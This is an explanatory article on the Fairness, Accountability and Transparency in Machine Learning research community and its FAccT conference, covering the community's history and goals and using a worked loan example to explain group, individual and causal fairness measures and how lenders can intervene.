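# Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning: A Research Community and Its Goals

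## What is the FAT/ML community, and how did it begin?

FAT/ML, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, is the name of a series of research workshops that began in December 2014 and of the community that formed around them. Its members study the computer systems that help banks, employers, courts and public agencies make decisions about people. They study whether these systems discriminate, whether anyone is held responsible for what they do, and whether the people affected can understand them. In 2018 the community started an annual conference, which was called FAT* (pronounced "fat star") for its first three meetings and was renamed FAccT in early 2020. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has backed the conference since 2019.

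### A lender's model

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record lists a borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. A computer searches these records, called the *training data*, for patterns that go with repayment. The search produces a *classifier*, a program that sorts new cases into categories, in this example "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes machine learning in general as the detection and use of statistical correlations to raise some measure of performance. Here the measure might be the share of past borrowers the classifier sorts correctly.

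Most classifiers first compute a *score*. For a new applicant it might be 0.83, which the lender reads as an 83 per cent chance of repayment. The lender then picks a *threshold*, say 0.80, and lends to everyone who scores above it. A threshold of 0.70 would bring in more customers but also more defaults. The right threshold depends on what a default costs and how much weight the lender gives to the good borrowers it turns away, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

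Before any of this, somebody also has to use judgement to decide what "repaid" means. In his 2016 lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the FAT/ML co-founder Solon Barocas called the outcome that a program predicts the *target variable*, and stressed that the right choice is often not obvious. One lender may count every borrower who eventually paid as a success, while another may count only those who never missed an instalment. People with irregular wages will look worse to the second lender, although they have done nothing different.

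Suppose that for many years this lender's staff turned down black applicants whom they would have accepted had they been white. If the lender trains the classifier to match the staff's old decisions, it will reproduce that pattern. If the lender trains it on actual repayment, the problem is harder to see. The people whom the staff refused never had a chance to repay, so the records contain few black borrowers, and the scores for black applicants may be inaccurate. Deleting the column for race does not solve this. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries much of the same information, which makes it a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for another. All of this can happen even if nobody at the lender today intends it. Jamie Morgenstern, a computer scientist who helped to run the 2019 conference, traced the field's ethical problems to this source in Georgia Tech's *Fairness in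 Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019), saying that much of the data is historical and often reflects the biases of its time.

Morgenstern also defined the three values. Fairness means that a system should work similarly well for all groups. Accountability means that researchers should be able to explain why a system behaves as it does. Transparency means that the people a system serves should be able to understand it.

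The definition of accountability is narrower than both the community's own use of the word and the everyday one, in which some person or institution has to answer for a decision and correct it if it was wrong. Under accountability, the organisers of FAT/ML (2018) asked how outsiders could test whether an algorithm complies with a policy, and whether one could prove that an algorithm behaves in a certain way without revealing it. On that reading, the lender could be accountable to a regulator who tests the classifier, while its customers are told nothing about how it works. A system can therefore satisfy one of the three values without the others, and research on one does not necessarily advance the other two.

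### The first workshop

Some researchers studied discrimination by algorithms before the community had a name. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) date the earliest work to 2008 or earlier and describe a trickle of papers in the years that followed. The topic had no gathering of its own until 12 December 2014, when Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held a one-day meeting in Montreal as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main conferences on machine learning.

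In their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas (2014) described growing anxieties about machine learning's role in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They relied heavily on a government report. At the start of 2014, President Obama had called for a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large sets of records. The reviewers concluded that big data could cause harm unrelated to privacy, which until then had been the usual worry about it. Decisions based on big data could discriminate unintentionally and leave already disadvantaged groups worse off. The reviewers also saw a threat to people's autonomy in decisions that no outsider could inspect. They recommended more technical expertise to stop discrimination, and more research into the danger of "encoding discrimination in automated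 decisions".

Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as an answer to that call. Their questions to the machine-learning community were mostly technical. They asked how a classifier can stay accurate once its designers have removed discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and whether a classifier can be expressive and still easy to interpret. They also asked whether a classifier will keep working once the public knows which signals it relies on. For example, if a lender's customers learn that the program rewards a second bank account, many may open one. Their last question was whether there are practical ways to test an existing classifier against a policy. The organisers also promised to address moral and legal issues. But their questions did not include whether a lender or a police force should use a classifier at all, an issue that critics inside the community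 later pressed.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, described the day in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with Anupam Datta on Google's advertising. They set up browsers with no history and gave each a made-up user, varying only whether the user was male or female. The "men" saw far more advertisements for career coaching connected with jobs paying over $200,000, but the researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertisers had caused the difference. O'Neil added that Google changes its algorithm constantly, so the same experiment an hour later might come out differently, a problem such tests still face.

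Sorelle Friedler, with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked on the proxy problem, in which other variables in a data set reveal a person's race. They defined precisely when a data set no longer contains that information. They also proposed a repair, which is to rank people within their own group and let the program use only that rank. O'Neil observed that this amounts to affirmative action, and she approved of it. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed an encrypted paper trail with which an institution could prove that it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. This guarantees only a fair procedure, since a lender can apply a discriminatory rule consistently to every applicant. The closing panel argued about whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models, how people would then change their scores, and who would gain.

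### From workshop to conference

The workshop was held in a different place each year, alongside a larger event. The second met in Lille on 11 July 2015 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, according to the Slovenian blog podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). The third met in New York on 18 November 2016. FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016) restated the values in more legal language, as non-discrimination, due process and understandability in decision-making. The first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency took place the same week, and Princeton CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* advertised the two together. The fourth workshop joined KDD, a data-mining conference, in Nova Scotia in August 2017. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), a paper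 from that meeting, considers how a wider public might join the argument over what is fair, which shows how the discussion had moved on. The fifth workshop met in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018. By then the organisers' list of topics included who should decide what is fair and whether there are dangers in turning fairness into a computational problem.

Interest from outside had grown quickly in the meantime. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* credits much of this growth to journalists and to lawyers who argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. It gives the most credit to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in the risk scores that American courts use. In 2018, Chouldechova and Roth described an unprecedented explosion of academic interest over two years, but said that the understanding of basic questions, such as what fairness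 should mean, was still at an early stage.

The first separate conference, FAT*, took place on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. In a press release archived by ACM FAccT, the organisers expected over 450 people and announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Ekstrand (2018), in *CFP*, reported afterwards that the meeting had sold out and that reviewers had accepted a quarter of the submissions. The asterisk in FAT* is a programmer's wildcard, which can stand for any text. Benthall, in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, says it signals that the conference covered more than FAT/ML and the sister workshops on recommender systems and language processing that fed into it. Benthall thought it only half right to call FAT* a computer science conference, since many of the committee chairs were law professors.

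The two best-paper prizes give a fair idea of the mixture. One went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson, who worked out mathematically how much accuracy a classifier must give up to satisfy a fairness requirement. The other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues for a case study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a risk score helps staff decide which calls to follow up. Benthall thought the conference was at its best when it least resembled computer science, and complained that many attendees were looking for technical fixes for problems with social and economic causes.

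In 2019 the conference affiliated with the ACM and moved to Atlanta, where Georgia Tech counted more than 500 people. The larger change was in whose papers could expect a proper review. Each submission track has its own reviewers, so the tracks determine whether a sociologist's paper goes to sociologists or to statisticians. For the first conference, danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, had announced a single joint track for social science, law and policy. ACM FAT* (2018) listed eight tracks for 2019, seven of them technical or empirical, with law, policy and "humanistic/critical analysis" sharing the eighth. ACM FAT* (2019) cut the number to five for 2020: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice and experience, and education. Papers that did well with their own reviewers also went to someone from a different track. Maya Ganesh, who served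 on the new social science committee, explained in _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_ (Ganesh, 2019) that the change came after scholars in the social sciences and humanities argued that fair results in machine learning systems would take more than "a computational tweak".

That third conference, held in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020, was the first in Europe. It drew 291 submissions, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to a count relayed in Raicu's *The "E" Word*. The general chairs of ACM FAT* (2020) still described the programme in their welcome as "centered on computer science", with strong contributions from other fields.

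The Barcelona conference also added sessions for criticism of the field to its main programme, under the name CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency). The chairs, Seda Gürses, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, invited journalists, activists, artists and public officials as well as academics. In their call, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reprinted in *CRAFT* (2019), they asked for debates, workshops and art exhibitions on the field's blind spots, and told anyone who only wanted to teach to apply for a tutorial instead. One session was called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy". Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, recalls a panel there on how academics, engineers and the public might refuse a system outright, a possibility that the questions of 2014 had left out.

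Looking back on CRAFT, Gangadharan and Gürses were not satisfied. They reported that the committee chose 13 sessions from 52 proposals and the chairs invited three more. Only two of the proposals came from computer scientists, whose methods were under discussion, although 12 of the 43 people on the selection committee had a background in computer science or engineering. The chairs also noted that researchers who preferred mathematical work were leaving for a symposium of their own, and asked whether CRAFT should continue. CRAFT sessions were still part of the programme in 2026.

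ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020) date the name change to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened. The organisers adopted the new name publicly as soon as the meeting ended. ACM FAccT says it changed the name to be more inclusive, and that the choice took a year and involved the community.

### The strategic plan of 2019

The executive committee of what is now ACM FAccT (2019) agreed a strategic plan for the conference on 15 January 2019, and the steering committee ratified it on 31 January. Several of the plan's eight goals are ones any ambitious conference would have, such as publishing the best work in its area, growing without losing quality and staying independent. Others are more specific. The conference should be a home for both computer scientists and people from the other disciplines the subject needs, maintain a "culture of modesty" out of respect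 for the gravity of the problems, and avoid being cut off from the rest of computer science.

The third goal sets the community's scope. Its "topical core" is work that tries to explain and reduce the *sociotechnical* problems that arise when computers make decisions or help people make them. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. In the lender's case, it would include the classifier, the staff who may overrule a score, the managers who set the threshold, and the applicants. The committee named problems to reduce but did not say what a society without them would look like.

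The committee also welcomed work beyond the core, an approach it called a "big tent." Researchers may study any kind of computational system, with any method, from mathematical theory to interviews. The harms they study may be *allocative*, as when a system denies somebody a loan or a job, or *representational*, as when a search engine returns demeaning pictures of a group without causing anyone a measurable loss.

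The conference does not accept work that lacks deep engagement with the social side of a problem, so it would reject a theorem about classifiers in general that ignores who would use them or on whom. It also does not accept work on purely hypothetical problems, such as what an imagined machine might do to an imagined society, because the committee wanted problems that are realistic in the near term.

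The second bound has affected the community's relations with researchers on AI safety, many of whom work on dangers from systems that do not yet exist. The bound excludes a way of working on a subject rather than the subject itself. The call for the 2027 ACM FAccT conference repeats both bounds almost word for word, but its list of welcome topics includes value alignment, threat models and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety".

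### The conference now

The ninth conference met from 25 to 28 June 2026 in Montréal, where the first workshop was held. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) describes how the programme chairs chose the papers. They received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 in 2025. They rejected 52 without review for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity, and sent the other 933 to 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, the senior members who oversee each paper's reviews. They accepted 325 papers, or 33 per cent of all submissions.

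For the first time, reviewers could ask for a revision before making a decision. They accepted only 109 papers outright and returned 304 to their authors, who had three and a half weeks to revise them. Of those, 216 were accepted, making up two thirds of the programme. Journals in law and the social sciences have long worked this way, while computer science conferences have usually accepted or rejected papers without asking for revisions. The chairs thought many papers had improved considerably. They also conceded that some authors had made every change the reviewers requested, were rejected anyway and felt misled, and that reviewers had too much work in too little time.

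Six focus areas have replaced the old tracks. Authors pick the areas that fit their paper, and the organisers use these choices to find suitable reviewers. The counts below use each paper's primary area.

| Focus area | What belongs in it | Accepted papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits and tests of data, models and systems; work on the measures themselves | 115 |
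| Experiences and interactions | How people perceive, use and are affected by systems; participatory design | 78 |
| Power and practice | Norms and power relations, studied through history, anthropology or sociology | 40 |
| System development and deployment | Designing and building systems that are fairer, safer or easier to explain | 32 |
| Law and policy | Regulation and legal doctrine, and how well they work | 30 |
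| Normative foundations and implications | Moral and political philosophy, theory of knowledge | 30 |

In 2014, Hardt and Barocas mainly asked how to build a classifier that does not discriminate. That kind of work fits best under system development and deployment, which now accounts for about one paper in ten. Evaluation accounts for more than a third, and law, philosophy and the study of power together account for nearly another third. The comparison is rough because authors classify their own papers, and a new measure of fairness could go under evaluation as easily as under development. Still, the community began by asking machine-learning researchers for better algorithms, and it now spends much more of its effort examining algorithms that other people have built and the institutions around them.

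The next conference is due to meet in Porto from 21 to 24 June 2027. Submissions closed on 3 November 2026, and authors should receive the first decisions on 22 December. The organisers have kept the revision stage and now separate minor from major revisions. ACM FAccT (2026), in its guide for authors, also forbids using language models to generate the text of a paper. Authors may use them for grammar or formatting if they disclose it, and every paper must include a statement about such use, even if there was none. The 2026 chairs had asked for a systematic policy after some reviewers who suspected undisclosed machine-written text spent their time enforcing the rules instead of judging the arguments.

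Two related conferences are easy to confuse with FAccT. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which the ACM runs with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also dates from 2018 and covers AI ethics broadly, including more speculative questions. Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) held its sixth meeting in Munich in November 2026 (EAAMO, 2026). Its researchers start from the design of markets and allocation schemes, and LMU Munich's *Call for Papers* (2026) gives its purpose as widening access to opportunity for underserved communities. Researchers at EAAMO might study how to get credit to people whom no lender serves, while those at FAccT would more often examine the lender.

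## How is non-discrimination turned into something that can be measured?

*Operationalising* a value means turning it into something people can measure, test or require. The usual starting point for non-discrimination is the law, which in the United States distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a lender refuses a woman it would have accepted if she were a man. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately burdens a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intends to discriminate. An employer who hires only people over six feet tall applies the same rule to everyone but will reject nearly all the women who apply, so the employer has to show that the job requires that height.

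Disparate impact is easier to measure than disparate treatment because it begins with a comparison of outcomes, while disparate treatment depends on why somebody made a decision. Under the long-standing *four-fifths rule* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A lower ratio counts as evidence of disparate impact. The rule is meant for hiring, but researchers apply the same calculation to loans. They still do so, even though President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

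### An example with 200 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B, and we know who would repay, which the lender cannot know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved and would default | 12 | 6 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 12 | 6 |
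| Refused and would have defaulted | 28 | 64 |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Here the base rates of repayment are 60 and 30 per cent, and the selection rates happen to be the same. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.5, well below 0.8, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

The ratio doesn't settle whether the lender discriminated unlawfully. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained to the EEOC how a disparate impact case proceeds in employment law. The plaintiff first shows a disproportionate effect. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would serve it equally well. By the same reasoning, the lender could answer that 80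 per cent of the people it approved in each group would repay, so its model predicts something a lender may legitimately care about. The applicants would then need to find a model that predicts as well and turns away fewer people in B.

Some computer scientists gave the name "disparate impact" to the ratio itself. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this incorrect because the ratio covers only the first step of the legal test.

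### Where the disparity comes from

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), published in the *California Law Review*, gives the best-known explanation of how a lender can arrive at such numbers without meaning to. It goes through data mining step by step, and Barocas and Selbst's testimony to the EEOC summarizes what can go wrong at each step.

Problems can start with the choice of target variable. Just as a lender has to decide what "repaid" means, an employer has to decide what makes a "good" employee, and some definitions can affect protected groups more than others. Barocas and Selbst concluded that, because many definitions serve an employer's purpose about equally well, the employer can try several and compare their effects before choosing one.

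The *labels* come next. These are the recorded outcomes of past cases from which the program learns, and they can pass on old prejudice, as the decisions of the lender's staff did. If supervisors have underrated disabled workers, the program will learn that disabled workers perform badly. Even accurate labels can mislead, because some people perform worse in a hostile workplace, and the record of their performance will count against the next applicant who resembles them.

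The *features*, the facts recorded about each person, may be too coarse. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups also attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed information would identify capable applicants whom employers miss by relying on reputation, but unlike the name of a university, it costs money to obtain.

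Proxies are harder to handle because using an accurate predictor can itself discriminate against a protected group. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Like a postcode, that distance can also reveal race. Evolv stopped using it, though other companies continued to. Barocas and Selbst found no obvious way to decide how closely a feature may correlate with membership of a protected group, or how useful it must be to justify using it despite the correlation. They thought disparate impact law was better suited to models that predict badly, since a court can in principle order an employer to fix a faulty model. If the model is accurate and the trait it predicts matters to the job, the employer has a good defence, even though the pattern the model relies on may result from earlier discrimination.

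Deleting the protected attribute leaves the proxies in place, as the lender's postcodes showed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deletion "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of *redundant encodings*, which are ways of working out the protected attribute from the other features. Even features much less revealing than a postcode can be enough in combination. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook that Barocas and Hardt wrote with Arvind Narayanan, uses the example of pinterest.com, whose American visitors were slightly more likely to be women. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues. If 101 independent clues each point to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A program that would have used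 the deleted attribute can build a substitute from the remaining features, and the resulting classifier will be practically the same.

Deleting group membership from the data can also do harm. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority whose children have tutors for the SAT, the American university entrance test, take it several times and report only their best score. The minority's children take it once, without a tutor. The same score therefore means different things in the two groups. A program without access to group membership has to use one rule for everybody. That rule will fit the majority, because there are more of them, and make most of its mistakes on the minority.

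### Measures that compare groups

Deleting the group column from the data does not prove that a lender's decisions are non-discriminatory, so researchers need to check the results. The measures below use four variables. G is the applicant's group, and Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. D is the lender's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and R is the score the lender uses to make that decision. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval among members of group A.

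*Demographic parity* holds when the lender selects every group at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails this measure because it approves 60 per cent of applicants in A and 30 per cent in B. People who favour the measure often assume that all groups have an equal claim to what is on offer. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out perfect prediction. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B, and would fail by the same margin. The measure also permits unfair treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that meets it by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group, then uses their failures as an excuse to stop choosing them. Carelessness would have much the same effect if the lender assessed A's applicants thoroughly and picked B's almost at random.

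*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only the people who have the favourable outcome. Those who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This probability is the *true positive rate*. It is 48 out of 60 in A and 24 out of 30 in B, which is 80 per cent in both, so the lender passes.

*Equalised odds*, from the same paper, adds a condition about everybody else. The *false positive rate*, the share of future defaulters who get a loan, must also be the same:

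P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The lender fails this test because it approves 12 of the 40 future defaulters in A (30 per cent) but 6 of the 70 in B (8.6 per cent). A future defaulter in A is therefore three and a half times as likely to be approved as one in B.

*Predictive parity* reverses the question and starts from the people whom the lender approved. A positive prediction should be correct equally often in every group:

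P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This probability is the classifier's *precision*. It is 48 out of 60 in A and 24 out of 30 in B, again 80 per cent in both, so the lender passes.

*Calibration* applies the same idea to the score. A given score should correspond to the same actual frequency of repayment in every group, and in the strict version that frequency equals the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r, for every score r

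The table of decisions contains no scores, so it can't show whether this holds. Suppose that in group A, 60 people score 0.8 and 40 score 0.3, while in group B, 30 people score 0.8, 20 score 0.3 and 50 score 0. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If, in each group, 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 would repay, 30 per cent of those who score 0.3 would, and none of those who score 0 would, then the score is calibrated and the totals match the table.

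| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (selection rate) | 60% | 30% | Fails, ratio 0.5 |
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 60% | 30% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds (true and false positive rates) | 80% and 30% | 80% and 8.6% | Fails |
| Predictive parity (precision) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Calibration (repayment at scores 0.8 and 0.3) | 80% and 30% | 80% and 30% | Passes |

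The lender can therefore cite some measures in its defence, while its critics cite others. More careful modelling would not end the disagreement, because no realistic classifier can pass every test when base rates are unequal. *Classification* traces several of these ideas to American debates about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Thorndike proposed at that time that the number of people selected from each group should match the number who would succeed. The lender passes this test too, since it selects 60 people from group A, where 60 would succeed, and 30 from group B, where 30 would succeed.

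Some of the measures are more demanding than others, and models often meet calibration without being trained to. In an example from the textbook, a standard model trained to predict incomes from US census data, without any fairness requirement, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A lender's score may therefore be calibrated even if the lender has done nothing to make it fairer.

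In practice, unlike in the example, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate its selection rates and precision, but not its true or false positive rates, unless it estimates them or lends to some people it would normally refuse. Chouldechova and Roth point out that such experiments raise a fairness question of their own, because somebody has to bear the burden.

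All of these measures are averages, so they can hide differences within a group. If 24 of the 30 people in B who would repay are men and six are women, the lender can reach its 80 per cent by approving all the men and none of the women. The measure can instead be applied to a very large number of overlapping subgroups rather than a few broad ones. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide which subgroups to include.

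### Measures that compare individuals

Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each person. Their principle, which researchers now call *individual fairness*, is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. To make this exact they assume a similarity measure d, which gives every pair of people a distance, with 0 for people who are alike for the purpose in hand. Let p(x) be the chance that applicant x gets a loan. For a yes-or-no decision the requirement is then

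|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of applicants x and y

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. Most lenders would fail this test because they use a cut-off, approving people just above it and rejecting people just below it. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Applicants who score 0.8 and 0.3 are then 0.5 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 50 percentage points. But the lender always approves the first and never the second, a difference of 100 points. The lender could comply by holding a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equals their score.

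Under that lottery the lender would still approve 60 people in A and 30 in B on average. Dwork and colleagues proved that, in general, an individually fair rule can produce a gap between two groups' selection rates as large as the distance between the groups. That distance is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. Individual fairness therefore guarantees demographic parity only for groups that are already alike. The distance between A and B is 0.3, so a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with individual fairness.

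Whether a classifier counts as fair under this definition depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues call the availability of d one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also note that it could be adjusted. Someone who thinks B's members had worse schools might treat the strongest applicants in B as similar to the strongest in A, whatever their scores, which is one way to understand affirmative action. But the argument about what is fair then becomes an argument about who is similar to whom. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical forecasts, still lists the need for a human definition of similarity, and the bias that may come with it, as a weakness of this family of measures.

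Another way to think about a single applicant is to ask what would have happened if that person had belonged to the other group. Matt Kusner and colleagues built a definition on this question in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Write D(A) for the decision the applicant would have received as a member of A, D(B) for the decision as a member of B, and X for the facts that the lender has observed. For an applicant from B, *counterfactual fairness* requires

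P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

Nobody can observe both decisions, so the analyst needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that describe what affects what. Suppose that in the model, members of A earn $36,000 on average, and discrimination at work lowers the income of members of B by $6,000. An applicant from B earns $32,000, which is $2,000 more than the model predicts for a member of B. The analyst attributes the difference to the applicant's own circumstances, and so calculates that the same person would have earned $38,000 in A. If the lender's cutoff is $35,000, it refuses this applicant but would have approved the same person as a member of A, which violates the requirement.

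*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes the remedy, which is to base the prediction only on things that group membership does not cause. In this example, the prediction would use the $2,000 but not the $32,000.

Whether the decision counts as fair depends on the causal model. Another analyst may believe that belonging to B lowers a person's income by only $2,000, and that the rest of the gap exists because the B applicants are younger. On that view, our applicant would have earned $34,000 in A, the lender would still have refused, and the same decision is fair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explicitly states the assumption that there is a true causal model of the world and that the analyst's model has to come close to it.

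More data may not show which of the two analysts is right. Hardt and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score directly uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which by itself determines who repays. Most people would judge the two scores very differently, yet the statistics for group, outcome and score are identical in both worlds. No test based only on those statistics, including every group measure above, can distinguish them. This is a reason to want causal models, but it also makes them hard to verify.

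### Three places to intervene

Once a lender has chosen a measure, it can change the data, the training or the decision threshold. Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $200. Its original policy then makes a profit of $3,600.

Richard Zemel and colleagues developed an algorithm that alters the data. It replaces each person's record with a new description that keeps as much of the original information as possible while making it impossible to tell which group the person belongs to. The algorithm assigns people to a set of typical profiles so that both groups are equally likely to get each profile. Any classifier that uses only the profiles will then select both groups at about the same rate, regardless of who builds it or for what purpose. The legal scholar Cofone also recommends altering the training data, on legal grounds, because blocking attributes does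 not work and leaving them alone does not prevent disparate impact.

Dwork and colleagues changed the training objective from finding the classifier with the smallest loss to finding the one with the smallest loss among those that satisfy individual fairness. This is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In the example there are only three unknowns, the chances of approval at scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If distance is again the difference between scores, the best solution is to toss a coin for each applicant with 0.8 and refuse everybody else. The lender then makes about 30 loans in A and 15 in B, the ratio between the groups is still 0.5, and its profit falls to $1,800. If a regulator ruled instead that people with 0.8 are not similar at all to anyone with a lower score, the original cut-off would satisfy individual fairness, and the same algorithm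 would let the lender keep it and lose no profit.

To set the threshold, Hardt and colleagues take a finished classifier and adjust only its decisions. For each group, they calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. They then choose the pair of rates with the lowest expected loss among those achievable in every group. Equal opportunity needs only a separate threshold for each group, while equalised odds may also require choosing at random between two thresholds.

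On the loan data, the score separates good borrowers from bad ones less well in A than in B, so A's rates set the limit under equalised odds. The most profitable solution leaves A unchanged and approves 21 future defaulters in B instead of 6, with no additional good borrowers, which leaves a profit of $600. Hardt and colleagues regard this sort of loss as an advantage, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the group to the lender and gives the lender a reason to collect better data. That works only if better data exist and the lender can't pass the loss on. A lender who just wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule can more easily do so by turning away 23 of the people it had approved in A, which keeps $2,680 of the profit but gives no one else in B a loan.

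Costs depend on the data, and their order was different in a real case. Hardt and colleagues tested several policies on American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published by race. *Classification* repeats the analysis with about 174,000 people and reports that a single threshold for everybody earned the most, equalised odds less, and demographic parity least. Demographic parity also gave black borrowers a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian borrowers.

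The textbook compares the three approaches. New data can serve any later use. Changing the training can give the best results, but requires access to the raw data and the training process. Separate thresholds for each group work even for a classifier bought from someone else, and for a very accurate score they are close to the best solution available. The usual objection to them is that the lender openly applies a different standard to each group, which looks like disparate treatment even when the purpose is to avoid disparate impact. Barocas and Selbst trace this conflict to two theories of what discrimination law is for. On the *anticlassification* view, the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex at all, which separate thresholds do. On the *antisubordination* view, it should stop disadvantaged groups from being kept down, and separate thresholds may help with that.

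### Does the number capture the value?

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to this debate a distinction that social scientists routinely make between a *construct* and its measurement. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness, a teacher's effectiveness or fairness. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and doing so always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement, which people overlook because they treat the two as the same.

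They propose two kinds of check. *Reliability* means that repeated measurements agree when what is being measured hasn't changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience received 6 out of 100 from a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teachers don't change that fast, so something was wrong with the model. *Validity* means that the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. American hospitals use models to choose patients for extra care, and many of these models predict patients' future costs as a substitute for their needs. Black patients had often had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were black. An ordinary test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because a model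 can predict costs very well and still misjudge needs.

Fairness measures that use Y have the same weakness. Equal opportunity compares people who "would repay", which in the Federal Reserve's data meant people with no record of being 90 days late on an account or of certain other credit problems. If the label is unfair to group B, equal true positive rates will hide the unfairness. Barocas listed construct validity among the problems of choosing a target variable in his 2016 lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning*, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same criticism to the evaluation of AI agents.

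Jacobs and Wallach consider fairness an even harder case because people disagree about what it is, not just how to measure it. The dispute between group and individual fairness is about how much one person's experience should matter when the averages are equal, even though it looks mathematical. They want researchers to say openly that this is a dispute about values. When experts argue about values in formulas, the people affected by the decision have little chance of joining in.

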